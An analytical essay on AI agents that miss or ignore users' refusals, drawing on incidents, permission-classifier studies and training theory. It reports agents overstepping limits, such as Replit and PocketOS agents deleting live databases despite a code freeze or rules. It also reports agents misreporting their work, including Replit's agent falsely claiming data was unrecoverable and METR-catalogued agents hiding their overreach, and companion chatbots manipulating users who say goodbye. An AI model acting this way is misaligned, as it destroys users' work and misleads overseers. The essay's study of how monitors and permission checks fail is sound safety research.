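Switching to Build mode is some evidence that a user wants the agent to go ahead, but a "no" should usually outweigh it. Suppose that 95 percent of people who switch want the agent to go ahead, and that 1 percent of them would answer "no" to mean "no need to ask". Suppose also that 90 percent of those who don't want the work done would answer "no". Among 1,000 people who switch, 9.5 would say "no" and mean "go ahead", while 45 would say it and mean "don't". A "no" would then have about a 17 percent chance of meaning "go ahead". Even if both errors were equally bad, the agent should go ahead only if more than about 4.7 percent of willing users would answer "no". It could also have asked one more question, which would have taken the user a second to answer.

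The user may not have meant to switch modes. One commenter thought that the programmer had switched and then typed "no". Others, in a longer copy of the discussion on Hacker News, suggested that OpenCode might switch automatically when a user accepts a plan. One of them said they had asked for a change to a plan and the program took the message as approval to build. If something like that happened here, the software misread the user and then passed that misreading to the model as fact.

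This looks like a failure of recognition, because the model read the word "no" and reasoned that it meant the opposite. That reasoning is better evidence than an apology because the model wrote it before acting, so it could have affected the action. But it may still be incomplete. The model may already have been inclined to start coding and produced a justification for doing so, in which case the inclination would be the real problem.

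A commenter who said they had worked on training data for a major AI company suggested that this inclination might come from how people rated the model's answers to unclear prompts. Many real users' prompts were so garbled that raters had to guess what the user meant. Training a model on those ratings would teach it to look past the literal words, which helps when someone types half a sentence but is harmful when the message is "no". This is one person's recollection, though it fits a complaint from another commenter, who had started adding "DO NOT EDIT CODE" to questions because Claude Code kept treating them as requests for changes.

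Several people blamed the user, arguing that an agent has to respond to every message, so someone who doesn't want anything done should not reply. But the model could have replied "OK, I'll leave it", and "no" was one of the two obvious answers to its question.

If OpenCode had still been in Plan mode, the harness should have blocked the edits however the model interpreted the reply. Not every planning mode works this way. Ronacher (2025), a programmer who examined Claude Code's version in December 2025, found that the program inserts a prompt when the user enters the mode, but he could identify no other enforcement. A user might reasonably assume that both modes block edits, but a prompt prevents them only as long as the model follows it. Some commenters argued that a user's "no" should itself lock the agent out of making changes, an option discussed later.

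### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a standing ban on any changes. The agent still deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

The agent said that it had panicked. It also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. That claim was easy to check and wrong, so there is little reason to trust the agent's claim that it panicked. The case does show that telling the agent about the freeze wasn't enough to enforce it. Replit's chief executive said that the deletion should never have been possible, and the company started separating the databases its agent uses for development from the ones that customers depend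 on.

In 2026 an agent deleted a database belonging to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), an article from the British accountancy body ICAEW, the agent was Cursor running a Claude model, and the deletion took nine seconds. The founder, Jeremy Crane, was watching but could do nothing. Even a perfect stop command would have been little use, because he would have had only those nine seconds to notice the problem, understand it and type a message.

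When Crane asked why it had done this, the agent quoted one of its own rules, never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks, and said that it had violated every principle it was given. The rule doesn't quite fit what the agent did, because git is software that tracks versions of code, and deleting a database isn't normally a git command. The agent may have broken the spirit of the rule, or other rules not quoted in the article. It could also have searched its instructions for a rule to cite in its apology. The quoted rule came from the software's makers, so this is weaker evidence of a missed refusal than Lemkin's case, in which the user himself had forbidden changes.

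### What catalogues of incidents can show

A collection of cases is more useful than a single story if the collectors explain how they chose the cases. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 incidents in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention.

| Where METR found the incidents | Number |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models' capabilities | 18 |
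| Anthropic's published reports on its models | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared them anonymously | 2 |

METR believes most of the 24 cases from Anthropic and OpenAI happened during real use. It left out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. For the public cases, it had an AI agent search for documents and kept every incident described in enough detail. For its own tests, it picked the cases that seemed most interesting in a quick review of more than 100 solutions in which a model had cheated.

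It then used Claude Opus 4.7 to grade how far each agent exceeded its task and how much the agent did to hide this. In 25 cases the agent both exceeded its task and deceived the user, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent managed to disable its monitors or erase the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases.

METR doesn't say how many of the agents broke an explicit prohibition, so the total can't be used to count missed refusals. Cheating on a test, for example, goes against the user's wishes even if she never forbade it. The catalogue also covers only deliberate overreach. If compaction erased Yue's instruction, her agent didn't knowingly break it, and her case wouldn't belong in the catalogue. Forgotten limits and undelivered messages may well be common, but the catalogue would mostly miss them.

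Nearly half the incidents come from Anthropic's reports, but that may only mean that Anthropic publishes more of them. METR says it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies didn't notice or disclose.

General incident databases cover a wider range of incidents, but they depend on news coverage, and their entries can disagree. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes Yue's agent as having "attempted" to delete her emails. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI-written entry in its own database, reports that the agent deleted hundreds. Because both databases include this incident, adding their totals together would count it twice.

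The number of new entries is a poor guide to whether things are getting worse. The AI Incident Database gained 148 incidents between May and July 2026, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). These included Yue's, which an editor added in June, four months after it happened. The count could therefore rise because editors added more entries, even if incidents had not become more frequent.

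These collections wouldn't give a failure rate even if they listed every failure, because they don't count the times an agent did as it was told. A hundred missed refusals would be alarming out of 1,000 refusals but much less so out of ten million. One well-documented case proves that a kind of failure can happen, and its details can help engineers fix it, as they did with OpenClaw's stop phrases. Estimating how often it happens requires sampling ordinary sessions, including those where nothing went wrong.

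Incident reports also can't tell us how often each kind of error occurs. A deleted database gets news coverage, but when an agent needlessly asks for permission, the user complains at most. We would expect published incidents to be mostly missed refusals even if missed requests were a hundred times as common.

Sometimes the parties disagree about whether the AI was at fault. ICAEW recounts a *Financial Times* report that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had disrupted one of the company's cloud services for 13 hours. Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role, which could have led to the same problem with any tool or a person typing commands. Both accounts could be partly right, since an overly broad permission may do no harm until an agent uses it.

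### Companion chatbots

People also refuse things from chatbots that have no tools. In companion apps such as Replika, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, the unwanted action is usually more talk. In *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi searched 35,105 negative reviews of Replika in Google's app store and found 800 that described sexual harassment by the chatbot. In about a fifth of these, the reviewers said the chatbot had persistently ignored boundaries they had set, for example by making further advances after they told it to stop.

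The 800 reviews make up 2.3 percent of the negative ones, but that isn't the share of users who had this experience, because most users never write a review and satisfied ones wouldn't be in the sample. The researchers had only the reviewers' side of each conversation, so they couldn't check how someone had worded a refusal or whether the chatbot had lost track of it. About a tenth of the 800 felt the app was trying to manipulate them into paying for an upgrade. If they were right, the problem would lie partly in what the company had built the chatbot to do, and better language understanding wouldn't solve it.

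De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp got closer to a real rate in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) because they recorded the response to every goodbye in a sample, whether or not anyone complained. The sample had 1,200 farewells across six companion apps. In roughly two out of five, the chatbot answered with a tactic that could keep the user talking, such as making them feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss, or describing itself as physically holding them back.

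Many of these replies make sense only as answers to a goodbye. A chatbot that responds with "You're leaving already?" has presumably recognised that the user wants to go but resists anyway, which is a failure of execution. A few replies ignored the goodbye altogether, and in those cases it's harder to tell whether the chatbot had missed it.

The user can close the app at any time, so one manipulative reply does far less harm than a deleted inbox. But in experiments with American adults, people who received manipulative farewells sent up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye as people who didn't. They stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. A company that measures success by time spent in the app would count this as an improvement, even though the users had said they wanted to leave. Companion chatbots can evidently let users leave without these tactics,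 since one of the six apps, a wellness app called Flourish, used none of them.

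## Records from deployed coding agents

Companies that run AI agents have records of ordinary sessions, so they can calculate failure rates, which incident reports can't supply. Anthropic has done this for Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether the agent's riskier actions may run. Auto mode is probably the best-documented system in everyday use that tries to infer whether a user has authorised an action. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), new sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor now start in auto mode on every plan.

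### What the classifier reads

Claude Code used to ask for approval before running a command or changing a file. Users who tired of the prompts could turn them off, but then they had no protection. Auto mode hands many of these decisions to a second language model, the classifier. According to Anthropic's manual page *Choose a permission mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (apart from simple lookups) and the project's main instruction file. The harness removes the agent's own remarks and tool results.

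Anthropic's engineers left the agent's remarks out of the classifier's input so that the agent couldn't argue for its own actions, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed to them. They left out tool results because an attacker may have planted instructions in a file or web page. But without this information, if the agent tries to cancel job 4172 and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

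The engineers also varied how much the classifier read. It did worse on a set of real overreaching actions when its input included the agent's remarks and tool results. When it read only the tool calls, it let the fewest of those actions through, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for, because it couldn't see their requests.

The classifier's instructions treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, much as the GDPR doesn't count silence as consent. A request to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work on the same code) doesn't authorise the agent to delete a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question. Similarly, Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* states that "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does.

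Auto mode requires different levels of permission for different actions. Routine work goes ahead without specific permission. For many destructive actions, the user's message has to describe the exact action. A few actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, stay blocked even if the user asks for them, and she has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Decision theory similarly recommends requiring stronger evidence of what the user wants when an action would do more harm. For the actions that stay blocked, no amount of evidence is enough.

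### Two stages, and the cost ratio they imply

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick verdict without reasoning and is instructed to block when in doubt. Only the actions it flags go to the second stage, which reads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. The second stage can release a flagged action but can't block one the first stage allowed. It can therefore reduce missed requests but not missed refusals, which it may increase.

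In March 2026 Anthropic published results for two sets of real actions: 10,000 ordinary tool calls from its employees' sessions, and 52 overreaching actions that an employee had rejected or someone had flagged afterwards.

| | Overreaching actions let through | Ordinary actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Both stages | 17% | 0.4% |

The miss rates are imprecise because the sample has only 52 overreaching actions. Seventeen percent of 52 is about nine cases, which is consistent with a true rate of about 9 to 30 percent. The 6.6 percent figure doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases, so it may be an average over several runs. The sample also leaves out overreaching actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may do better or worse on those.

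Adding the second stage saves 8.1 needless blocks per 100 ordinary actions and lets through another 10.4 of every 100 overreaching ones. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how common overreaching is. If *s* is the share of actions that overreach, M the cost of a missed refusal and R the cost of a missed request, the second stage is worthwhile when *s* × 0.104 × M is less than (1 − *s*) × 0.081 × R, or:

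M/R < 0.78 × (1 − *s*)/*s*

Anthropic's account does not give a figure for *s*, so the table uses three possible values. The last column assumes that a needless block delays the user by ten seconds.

| Share of actions that overreach | The second stage is worthwhile if M/R is below | Equivalent limit on M |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 77 | 13 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 778 | 2.2 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7,788 | 22 hours |

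Anthropic's choice to use both stages therefore doesn't mean that it considers the two errors about equally bad. If one action in 1,000 overreaches, the choice is consistent with a missed refusal being hundreds of times as bad as a missed request. But the choice would be hard to justify if the average overreach lost someone a day's work. Because the sample is so small, the true limits could easily be half or twice those in the table.

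Losing ten seconds to a single block is reasonable, because the agent usually finds another way to proceed. But the approval prompts return once a session reaches 20 blocks. With the first stage alone, that would happen after about 235 ordinary actions on average, compared with about 5,000 with both stages. A user who tires of the prompts may turn off the checks altogether, which would let every overreaching action through. In its August 2026 account of making auto mode the default, Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission checks bypassed. A more lenient classifier could prevent more missed refusals overall if it leads enough of those users to leave it on.

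### Approval that doesn't cover the action

Anthropic's engineers examined the misses and found that the classifier had usually detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. In one example, the user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed changes to a project's code). The agent tried to force-push, and the classifier accepted the user's words as permission although they didn't mention overwriting anything. In other cases, the classifier extended the user's earlier approval of a similar action to a new one.

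The engineers call this "approval-shaped evidence". The classifier finds a sign of consent and stops before checking whether it covers what the agent is about to do. A restaurant-booking assistant would make the same mistake if its user said "sort out Friday's dinner" and it paid a large non-refundable deposit. The deposit is related to her request, but she never agreed to risk the money.

Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions and found no change that did more good than harm. Many of the misses arise in the second stage, where the model reasons about what it has read. Reasoning may give it more opportunity to justify a generous interpretation, much as the coding agent described earlier concluded that "no" meant "stop asking". But the first stage also has stricter instructions, to block when in doubt, so the figures can't separate the effect of those instructions from the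 effect of reasoning.

### How carefully people check

Anthropic's engineers consider a 17 percent miss rate a substantial improvement for someone who would otherwise run the agent with no checks, but they concede that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully. Whether the rate is acceptable therefore depends on how many people read prompts that carefully.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the agent's plans. The company suspects that many people approve commands by reflex. That is plausible, but a careful user would also approve nearly all commands, because most are harmless. The two rates also measure different things, since users reject a plan by choosing "No, keep planning" and then telling the agent what to change. Many of them presumably want a better plan and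 don't object to the task itself.

An experiment gives more direct evidence. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage. The testers rejected 13.6 percent of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89 percent of them.

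| | Tester rejected it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked it** | 137 | 800 |
| **Classifier allowed it** | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. Pairing the classifier with a reviewer this inattentive would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89 percent to 89.6 percent. Testers also became less attentive during the session, rejecting about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

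The testers had no code of their own to lose, so people might be more careful with their own work. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. Still, 910 people clicked "approve" on a command that hardly any of them could have wanted. Such a click is weak evidence of what a person intended, which is a problem for using approvals as training labels.

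Anthropic also compared real sessions with manual approval to those in auto mode, using sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A language model rated how much harm each session's actions did and how explicitly the user had asked for them. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

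This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users choose their own mode and may choose differently for different work. Someone about to change a live database might switch to manual approval because the task is dangerous. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often serious harm happens in ordinary use.

### How often users interrupt

Users can also stop the agent while it is working. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study of millions of interactions with the company's models. New users interrupted Claude Code in about 5 percent of its turns, and experienced users in about 9 percent.

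Experienced users also let the agent run without individual approvals more often, in over 40 percent of sessions compared with about 20 percent for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers approve each step in advance and so have less reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users' more frequent interruptions don't mean the agent behaves worse for them.

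Many interruptions aren't refusals. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 percent of cases), and someone who adds a forgotten detail still wants the job done. In another 17 percent, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in only 5 percent to change the requirements.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent dataset, collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to make their logs public. Users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5 percent of turns, and the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3 percent. By contrast, Anthropic had found that on complex tasks Claude Code paused to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. The developers who share their logs are early adopters working on public projects, which may account for some of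 the difference.

Objections after the agent had finished a turn were far more common. Baumann and colleagues used a language model to label users' messages and found that about 46 percent of prompts corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something had failed. Some of these prompts, such as "The test still fails", are complaints but not refusals, so the share with negative intent must be lower. Still, objections are much more common in real sessions than cancellations were in the booking datasets described earlier.

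The low rate of questions also matters, because asking is often the choice with the least downside when the user's intent is uncertain. According to Anthropic's manual, auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, although Claude still asks when the user's instructions call for it. This reduces interruptions but leaves more of the uncertain cases to the classifier.

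None of these rates measures how often the agent disobeyed. An interruption counts the same whether the agent stopped at once or ran another ten commands. Since SWE-chat contains complete records of tool calls, researchers could check what the agent did after each interruption and calculate a rate of missed refusals from ordinary use.

### When the request leaves the limits unstated

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode independently in *Measuring the Permission Gate* and found a miss rate of 81 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 74 to 87. They used 128 software maintenance requests that made the user's goal clear but left open what the agent could change or how much risk was acceptable.

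Some of the agent's actions never went to the classifier. Of the 160 that did, the classifier blocked 29.7 percent of the overreaching ones and 31.9 percent of the permitted ones, so it distinguished between the two no better than chance.

Ji and colleagues say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17 percent, because the tasks are so different. Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work, and a person had recognised in each that the agent was going too far. The benchmark's requests are deliberately ambiguous, and an answer key defines what the user would have wanted. The classifier has also missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and, after improvements, 7 percent of a set of attacks devised with the safety company Apollo Research. Its miss rate ranges from under 6 to 81 percent depending on the test.

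A November 2026 study explains much of the gap. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks with newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, each of which has its own permission check. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files from a range of experiments but doesn't say whose. The answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own files. An agent tried to delete someone else's, and its permission check approved the deletion.

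Of the 143 overreaching actions that the three agents attempted, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. The agents rarely overreached when the user named the target directly. When requests were vaguest, Claude Code and Qwen Code overreached in 31 percent of tasks and Codex in 75 percent.

The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating its limits, for example that the agent could delete only files belonging to a certain person and project. They had each check judge the same actions again.

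| | Overreaching actions let through, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The samples are small, and the checks sometimes give different verdicts on the same action. In three runs on the original requests, Claude Code's check missed 10, 13 and 16 of the same 24 actions. But the improvement is far larger than that variation. Both kinds of error also fell, whereas changing a threshold can only reduce one by increasing the other. Giving the check information about what the user wants therefore makes it better at distinguishing the cases.

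Using a stronger model was much less effective. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the classifier, Claude Code missed 1 of the 24 overreaching actions instead of 10, which would look like progress to anyone who counted only missed refusals. But the classifier was malfunctioning. It declined to give a verdict on any of the 197 actions that reached its second stage, and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, needless blocks rose from 23 to 134.

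Clear limits didn't eliminate errors either. Codex's check rates both how well the user has authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run with the limits stated, it rated 30 actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, then approved 16 of them. In its explanations, it usually mentioned that the action was reversible or limited in scale. Weighing the possible damage makes sense when the user's wishes are unclear, but once she has set a limit, an action that crosses it is a violation even if the damage would be small.

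Yang and colleagues got their most encouraging result when they had the agents redo the tasks from the beginning with the limits included. Across the three products, 91 of the 384 original runs had ended with changes outside the user's limits, but no agent attempted such a change in the 384 new runs. The share of Claude Code's tasks that ended exactly as the answer key required rose from 25 to 94 percent.

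So these agents did respect limits that were part of the request. The sentences came from the answer key, though, and real users often don't know in advance which limits they will need to state. The 384 runs also used only eight different sentences, so they are weaker evidence than 384 separate instructions would be. The 81 percent miss rate mostly reflects wishes the user never expressed, so it doesn't show that auto mode ignores four out of five refusals. In the file-deletion example, the agent should have asked whose files the user meant.

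### Limits stated in conversation

If a user does state a limit, auto mode's classifier is supposed to enforce it. Anthropic's manual gives the examples "don't push" and "wait until I review before deploying". The classifier then blocks matching actions even if it would normally allow them, and the limit applies until the user lifts it in a later message. The agent can't lift it by deciding that the condition has been met. This is a sensible precaution, given that the agent in Wang and colleagues' experiment sometimes started deleting email after a message containing only "continue".

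But the classifier finds these limits by rereading the conversation each time it checks an action, rather than storing them separately. The manual warns that a limit can be lost if context compaction removes the message that contained it. The agent reads the compacted conversation too, so both can lose the limit at once, which makes the classifier less valuable than a check that fails independently. If compaction caused the OpenClaw inbox case, a classifier like this one could also have lost the instruction, though it might have blocked a mass deletion for other reasons.

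For limits that must last, Anthropic recommends rules that the harness enforces.

| How the user sets the limit | Effect in auto mode |
|---|---|
| Says "don't push until I review" in the conversation | The classifier blocks pushes, but compaction can remove the limit |
| Writes "never force push" in the project's instruction file | Both the agent and the classifier read the instruction |
| Adds an "ask" rule for the command | The harness always asks the user first |
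| Adds a "deny" rule for the command | The harness always blocks the command, even if the user later asks for it |

The stronger options create more missed requests. A user who forbids pushing with a deny rule and then changes her mind has to edit her settings, because telling the agent to go ahead won't work. An ask rule avoids this but interrupts her each time. It seems the better choice for anything she expects to allow eventually.

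The user also has to know that these rules exist. If she becomes nervous, she might type "go back to asking me before you do anything". According to Anthropic's manual, asking Claude in the conversation doesn't change the permission mode, so she would have to use a keyboard shortcut or menu. The classifier might still treat her message as a limit, but that limit would have the same weakness as any other stated in conversation. The harness would be safer if it detected such requests and offered to switch modes.

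### Overreaching knowingly

A permission check has fewer actions to block if the agent seldom overreaches. Developers report how often their models overreach in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 rates Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of the earlier Opus 4.8, but says the model still sometimes takes "reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals". When researchers examined the model's internal activity during these actions, they found signs that it was aware of doing something it shouldn't.

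That would make these failures of execution. Teaching such a model to recognise refusals more accurately wouldn't help much, but a harness could still block the action. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2, so the finding may not apply to its current models.

Another of Anthropic's system cards lists two tests of destructive or reckless behaviour, one in a simulated environment and one that replays Claude Code sessions to see what the model does next. These tests only partly measure whether a model obeys its user, since the user may have asked for the destructive action. But a developer who already replays real sessions could use those sessions to run the experiment proposed earlier, in which copies of the same session continue with a "yes" or a "no".

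## How training and design could weight missed refusals

A developer who ran that experiment and found too many missed refusals could retrain the model, change the harness, or do both. Retraining is harder than it sounds because most training methods treat all errors alike. The developer has to build the cost ratio into whatever the model learns from, and the obvious way to do this can stop working unnoticed.

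### Weighting the loss

A classifier learns by adjusting its parameters to reduce its loss, a score for how badly its outputs fit the labelled examples. Suppose it reads a user's latest message and outputs a number q between 0 and 1, with higher values meaning she is more likely to want the action. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log q if she wanted the action and −log(1 − q) if she didn't. To make missed refusals count for more, a designer can multiply the loss on every refusal by M and on every request by R.

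Take a group of messages that the classifier can't tell apart, and let p be the share whose senders want the action. The average weighted loss for the group is:

−Rp log q − M(1 − p) log(1 − q)

This is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when Rp/q = M(1 − p)/(1 − q). Solving for q gives the best-fitting output:

q = Rp / (Rp + M(1 − p))

Suppose that M = 100, R = 5, and 90 percent of the people who type "actually, leave it" at a certain point still want the table. The best-fitting output q is then 4.5/(4.5 + 10), or about 0.31, so an assistant that acts only when q is above 0.5 won't book. In general, q is above 0.5 exactly when Rp > M(1 − p), or equivalently when p > M/(M + R). Training with these weights therefore lets the assistant use a cutoff of 0.5 on q instead of a cutoff of M/(M + R) on p.

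The weights also change what the output means, so the 0.31 is not the probability that she wants the table. A designer who trains with the weights and then applies the 0.952 threshold counts the costs twice. The assistant would then act only if the odds that she wants the table were better than 400 to 1, the square of the cost ratio, which requires being 99.75 percent sure. A designer should use either the weights or the threshold, or convert the output back to a probability with p = Mq / (Mq + R(1 − q)) before applying the threshold.

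The threshold is usually easier to work with, because the designer can set a different one for each tool and change it without retraining. Weights help most when a model is too simple to get every example right, since they push it to miss requests rather than refusals.

### Why the weights can fade

Large neural networks are seldom too simple in this sense. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 pictures of each and weighting one animal up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many pictures the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear effect. On a typical new picture, 82 percent of 17 differently weighted networks agreed on the label, about the same as the 78 percent among networks that differed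 only in their random starting points.

The formula above suggests why. A large network can memorise each training example separately, so in effect p is either 1 or 0 for each of them, and then q is also 1 or 0 whatever the weights are. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) analyses the effect formally. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple way to picture it. Training a linear classifier for long enough on data it can separate puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Giving a refusal a weight of 3 is like including it three times, and extra copies of a point don't move that boundary.

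One remedy is to stop training early. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT to judge whether two sentences meant the same thing. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes through the data, but with extreme weights its behaviour took more than 100 passes to settle, so ordinary fine-tuning may end while the weights still matter. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, also preserved some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Neither the stopping time nor the size of an L2 penalty depends on the harm of an unwanted booking, so a designer who sets M/R to 20 can't tell what ratio the finished model reflects.

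Wang, Chatterji and colleagues blame the loss function for the weights losing their effect. Cross-entropy shrinks exponentially as the network becomes more confident, and when they used a loss that shrinks more slowly, the weights kept their effect. That loss beat weighted cross-entropy by as much as 9 percent in accuracy. But their theory recommends weighting the rarer class by roughly the cube of the imbalance, which would be about 1,000 if requests outnumbered refusals ten to one. So a designer still couldn't set the right weight just from how much worse a missed refusal is than a missed request.

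Another option is to retrain only the last layer of a large network, which may be too small to fit every example. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies how to weight errors in that case. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) compares several cost-sensitive training methods and finds that none consistently beats plain cross-entropy. On one set of wildlife images, weighting raised a cost-based error measure from 10.39 to 11.08 percent when the network's features stayed fixed, and lowered it from 9.34 to 8.77 percent when the whole network was trained. Fine-tuning the whole network helped more than any weighting scheme did with fixed features.

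For a classifier, it seems best to use the cost ratio to set the threshold, and to train the model to tell refusals from requests more accurately.

### Why an agent may never learn to check

An agent normally produces its next tool call, not a probability that its designer could compare with a threshold. Developers shape much of this behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The rewards therefore have to reflect the cost ratio.

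Suppose an agent can check for a retraction before each important step. (The numbers here are invented.) Checking takes time and occasionally makes the agent drop something the user still wanted, which costs it an average of 0.02 in reward per ordinary episode. An agent that never checks misses every retraction, and checking prevents 80 percent of those misses. If a share s of episodes contains a retraction and the penalty for missing one is P, checking pays when:

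s × 0.8 × P > (1 − s) × 0.02

| Share of episodes with a retraction | Penalty above which checking pays |
|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 25 |
| 1 percent | 2.5 |
| 5 percent | 0.48 |
| 20 percent | 0.1 |

A penalty for missed retractions can be too small even when it equals the reward for completing a task. If both are 1 and only 1 percent of episodes contain a retraction, an agent that checks for retractions gains 0.008 per episode from checking but loses about 0.02. It would therefore earn more reward by ignoring its user.

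A larger penalty makes checking worthwhile, but the agent still has to discover this. Suppose it checks in 5 percent of episodes early on and learns from batches of 256. In each batch, about 13 of its checks happen in ordinary episodes and slightly reduce its reward. A check catches a retraction in only about one batch in ten. Most batches therefore discourage checking slightly. If the agent stops checking before it has caught enough retractions, the size of the penalty no longer matters because the agent never experiences avoiding it by checking.

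Something similar happens when a network learns from labelled examples. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. It could tell the common digits apart by step 40, but the rare ones only by step 183. With extra weight on the rare digits, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, the delay grows with the square root of the imbalance, so features of a class that is 100 times rarer take about ten times as long to learn. The extra weight doesn't change where training ends up, which agrees with Byrd and Lipton, but without it, a developer who stops at a sensible point may stop before the network has learned the rare cases.

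The usual remedy is to oversample retractions until they appear in, say, 20 percent of training episodes. The agent then gets plenty of practice with them, and a penalty of just over 0.1 is enough. Byrd and Lipton found that changing the mix of examples by leaving out part of one class had a lasting effect on their networks, while weighting the examples did not.

Oversampling retractions also raises the effective penalty for missing one, though. Increasing their share from 1 to 20 percent multiplies the odds of a retraction by about 25, so a penalty of 1 in the enriched training has the same effect on the decision to check as a penalty of 25 at the real rate. A designer who thinks a missed retraction deserves a penalty of 5 at the real rate should use about 0.2 in the enriched training.

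Training on the enriched data also teaches the agent to expect retractions. A message with an even chance of being a retraction in that data would be one only about 4 percent of the time at the real rate, so the agent could abandon a lot of work that people wanted. But the appropriate rate isn't obvious. Although one session in a hundred might contain a retraction, retractions make up a far larger share of the messages that arrive while the agent is working, which are the ones it has to interpret.

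Developers can also make checking easier. If the harness gives the model each new message before its next step, the agent doesn't have to check for messages itself, and most of the 0.02 disappears.

### Where the refusals could come from

Any training method needs examples of refusals, and ordinary datasets contain few. One source is matched pairs of examples that are nearly identical except for what the user wants. Developers can already produce such pairs in bulk. Yoon and colleagues built more than 100,000 for their negation training, and Liu and colleagues automated the process for agents.

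Their pipeline generates a valid task, then changes one element so that the agent should hold back. Software runs the original task from start to finish to confirm that it works, and a language model from a different family looks for reasons why going ahead with the changed task might be fine. For refusals, the changed element would be a message from the user, "keep going" in one copy and "leave it there" in the other. An agent trained on both copies can't earn its reward by stopping at every interruption.

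Pairs written in advance can't react to what the agent does, as a real user would. A developer can train the agent with a simulated user, a second model that follows the work and cancels at a chosen moment, which could be one step or fifty steps before a payment. The developer sets the simulated user's goal and so knows the right response. The simulated user should sometimes interrupt to add a detail, ask a question or say that everything looks good. If every interruption is a cancellation, the agent may learn to stop whenever it is interrupted.

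The main weakness is a lack of realism. Language models tend to write complete, unambiguous sentences, unlike a person who has just noticed her files disappearing.

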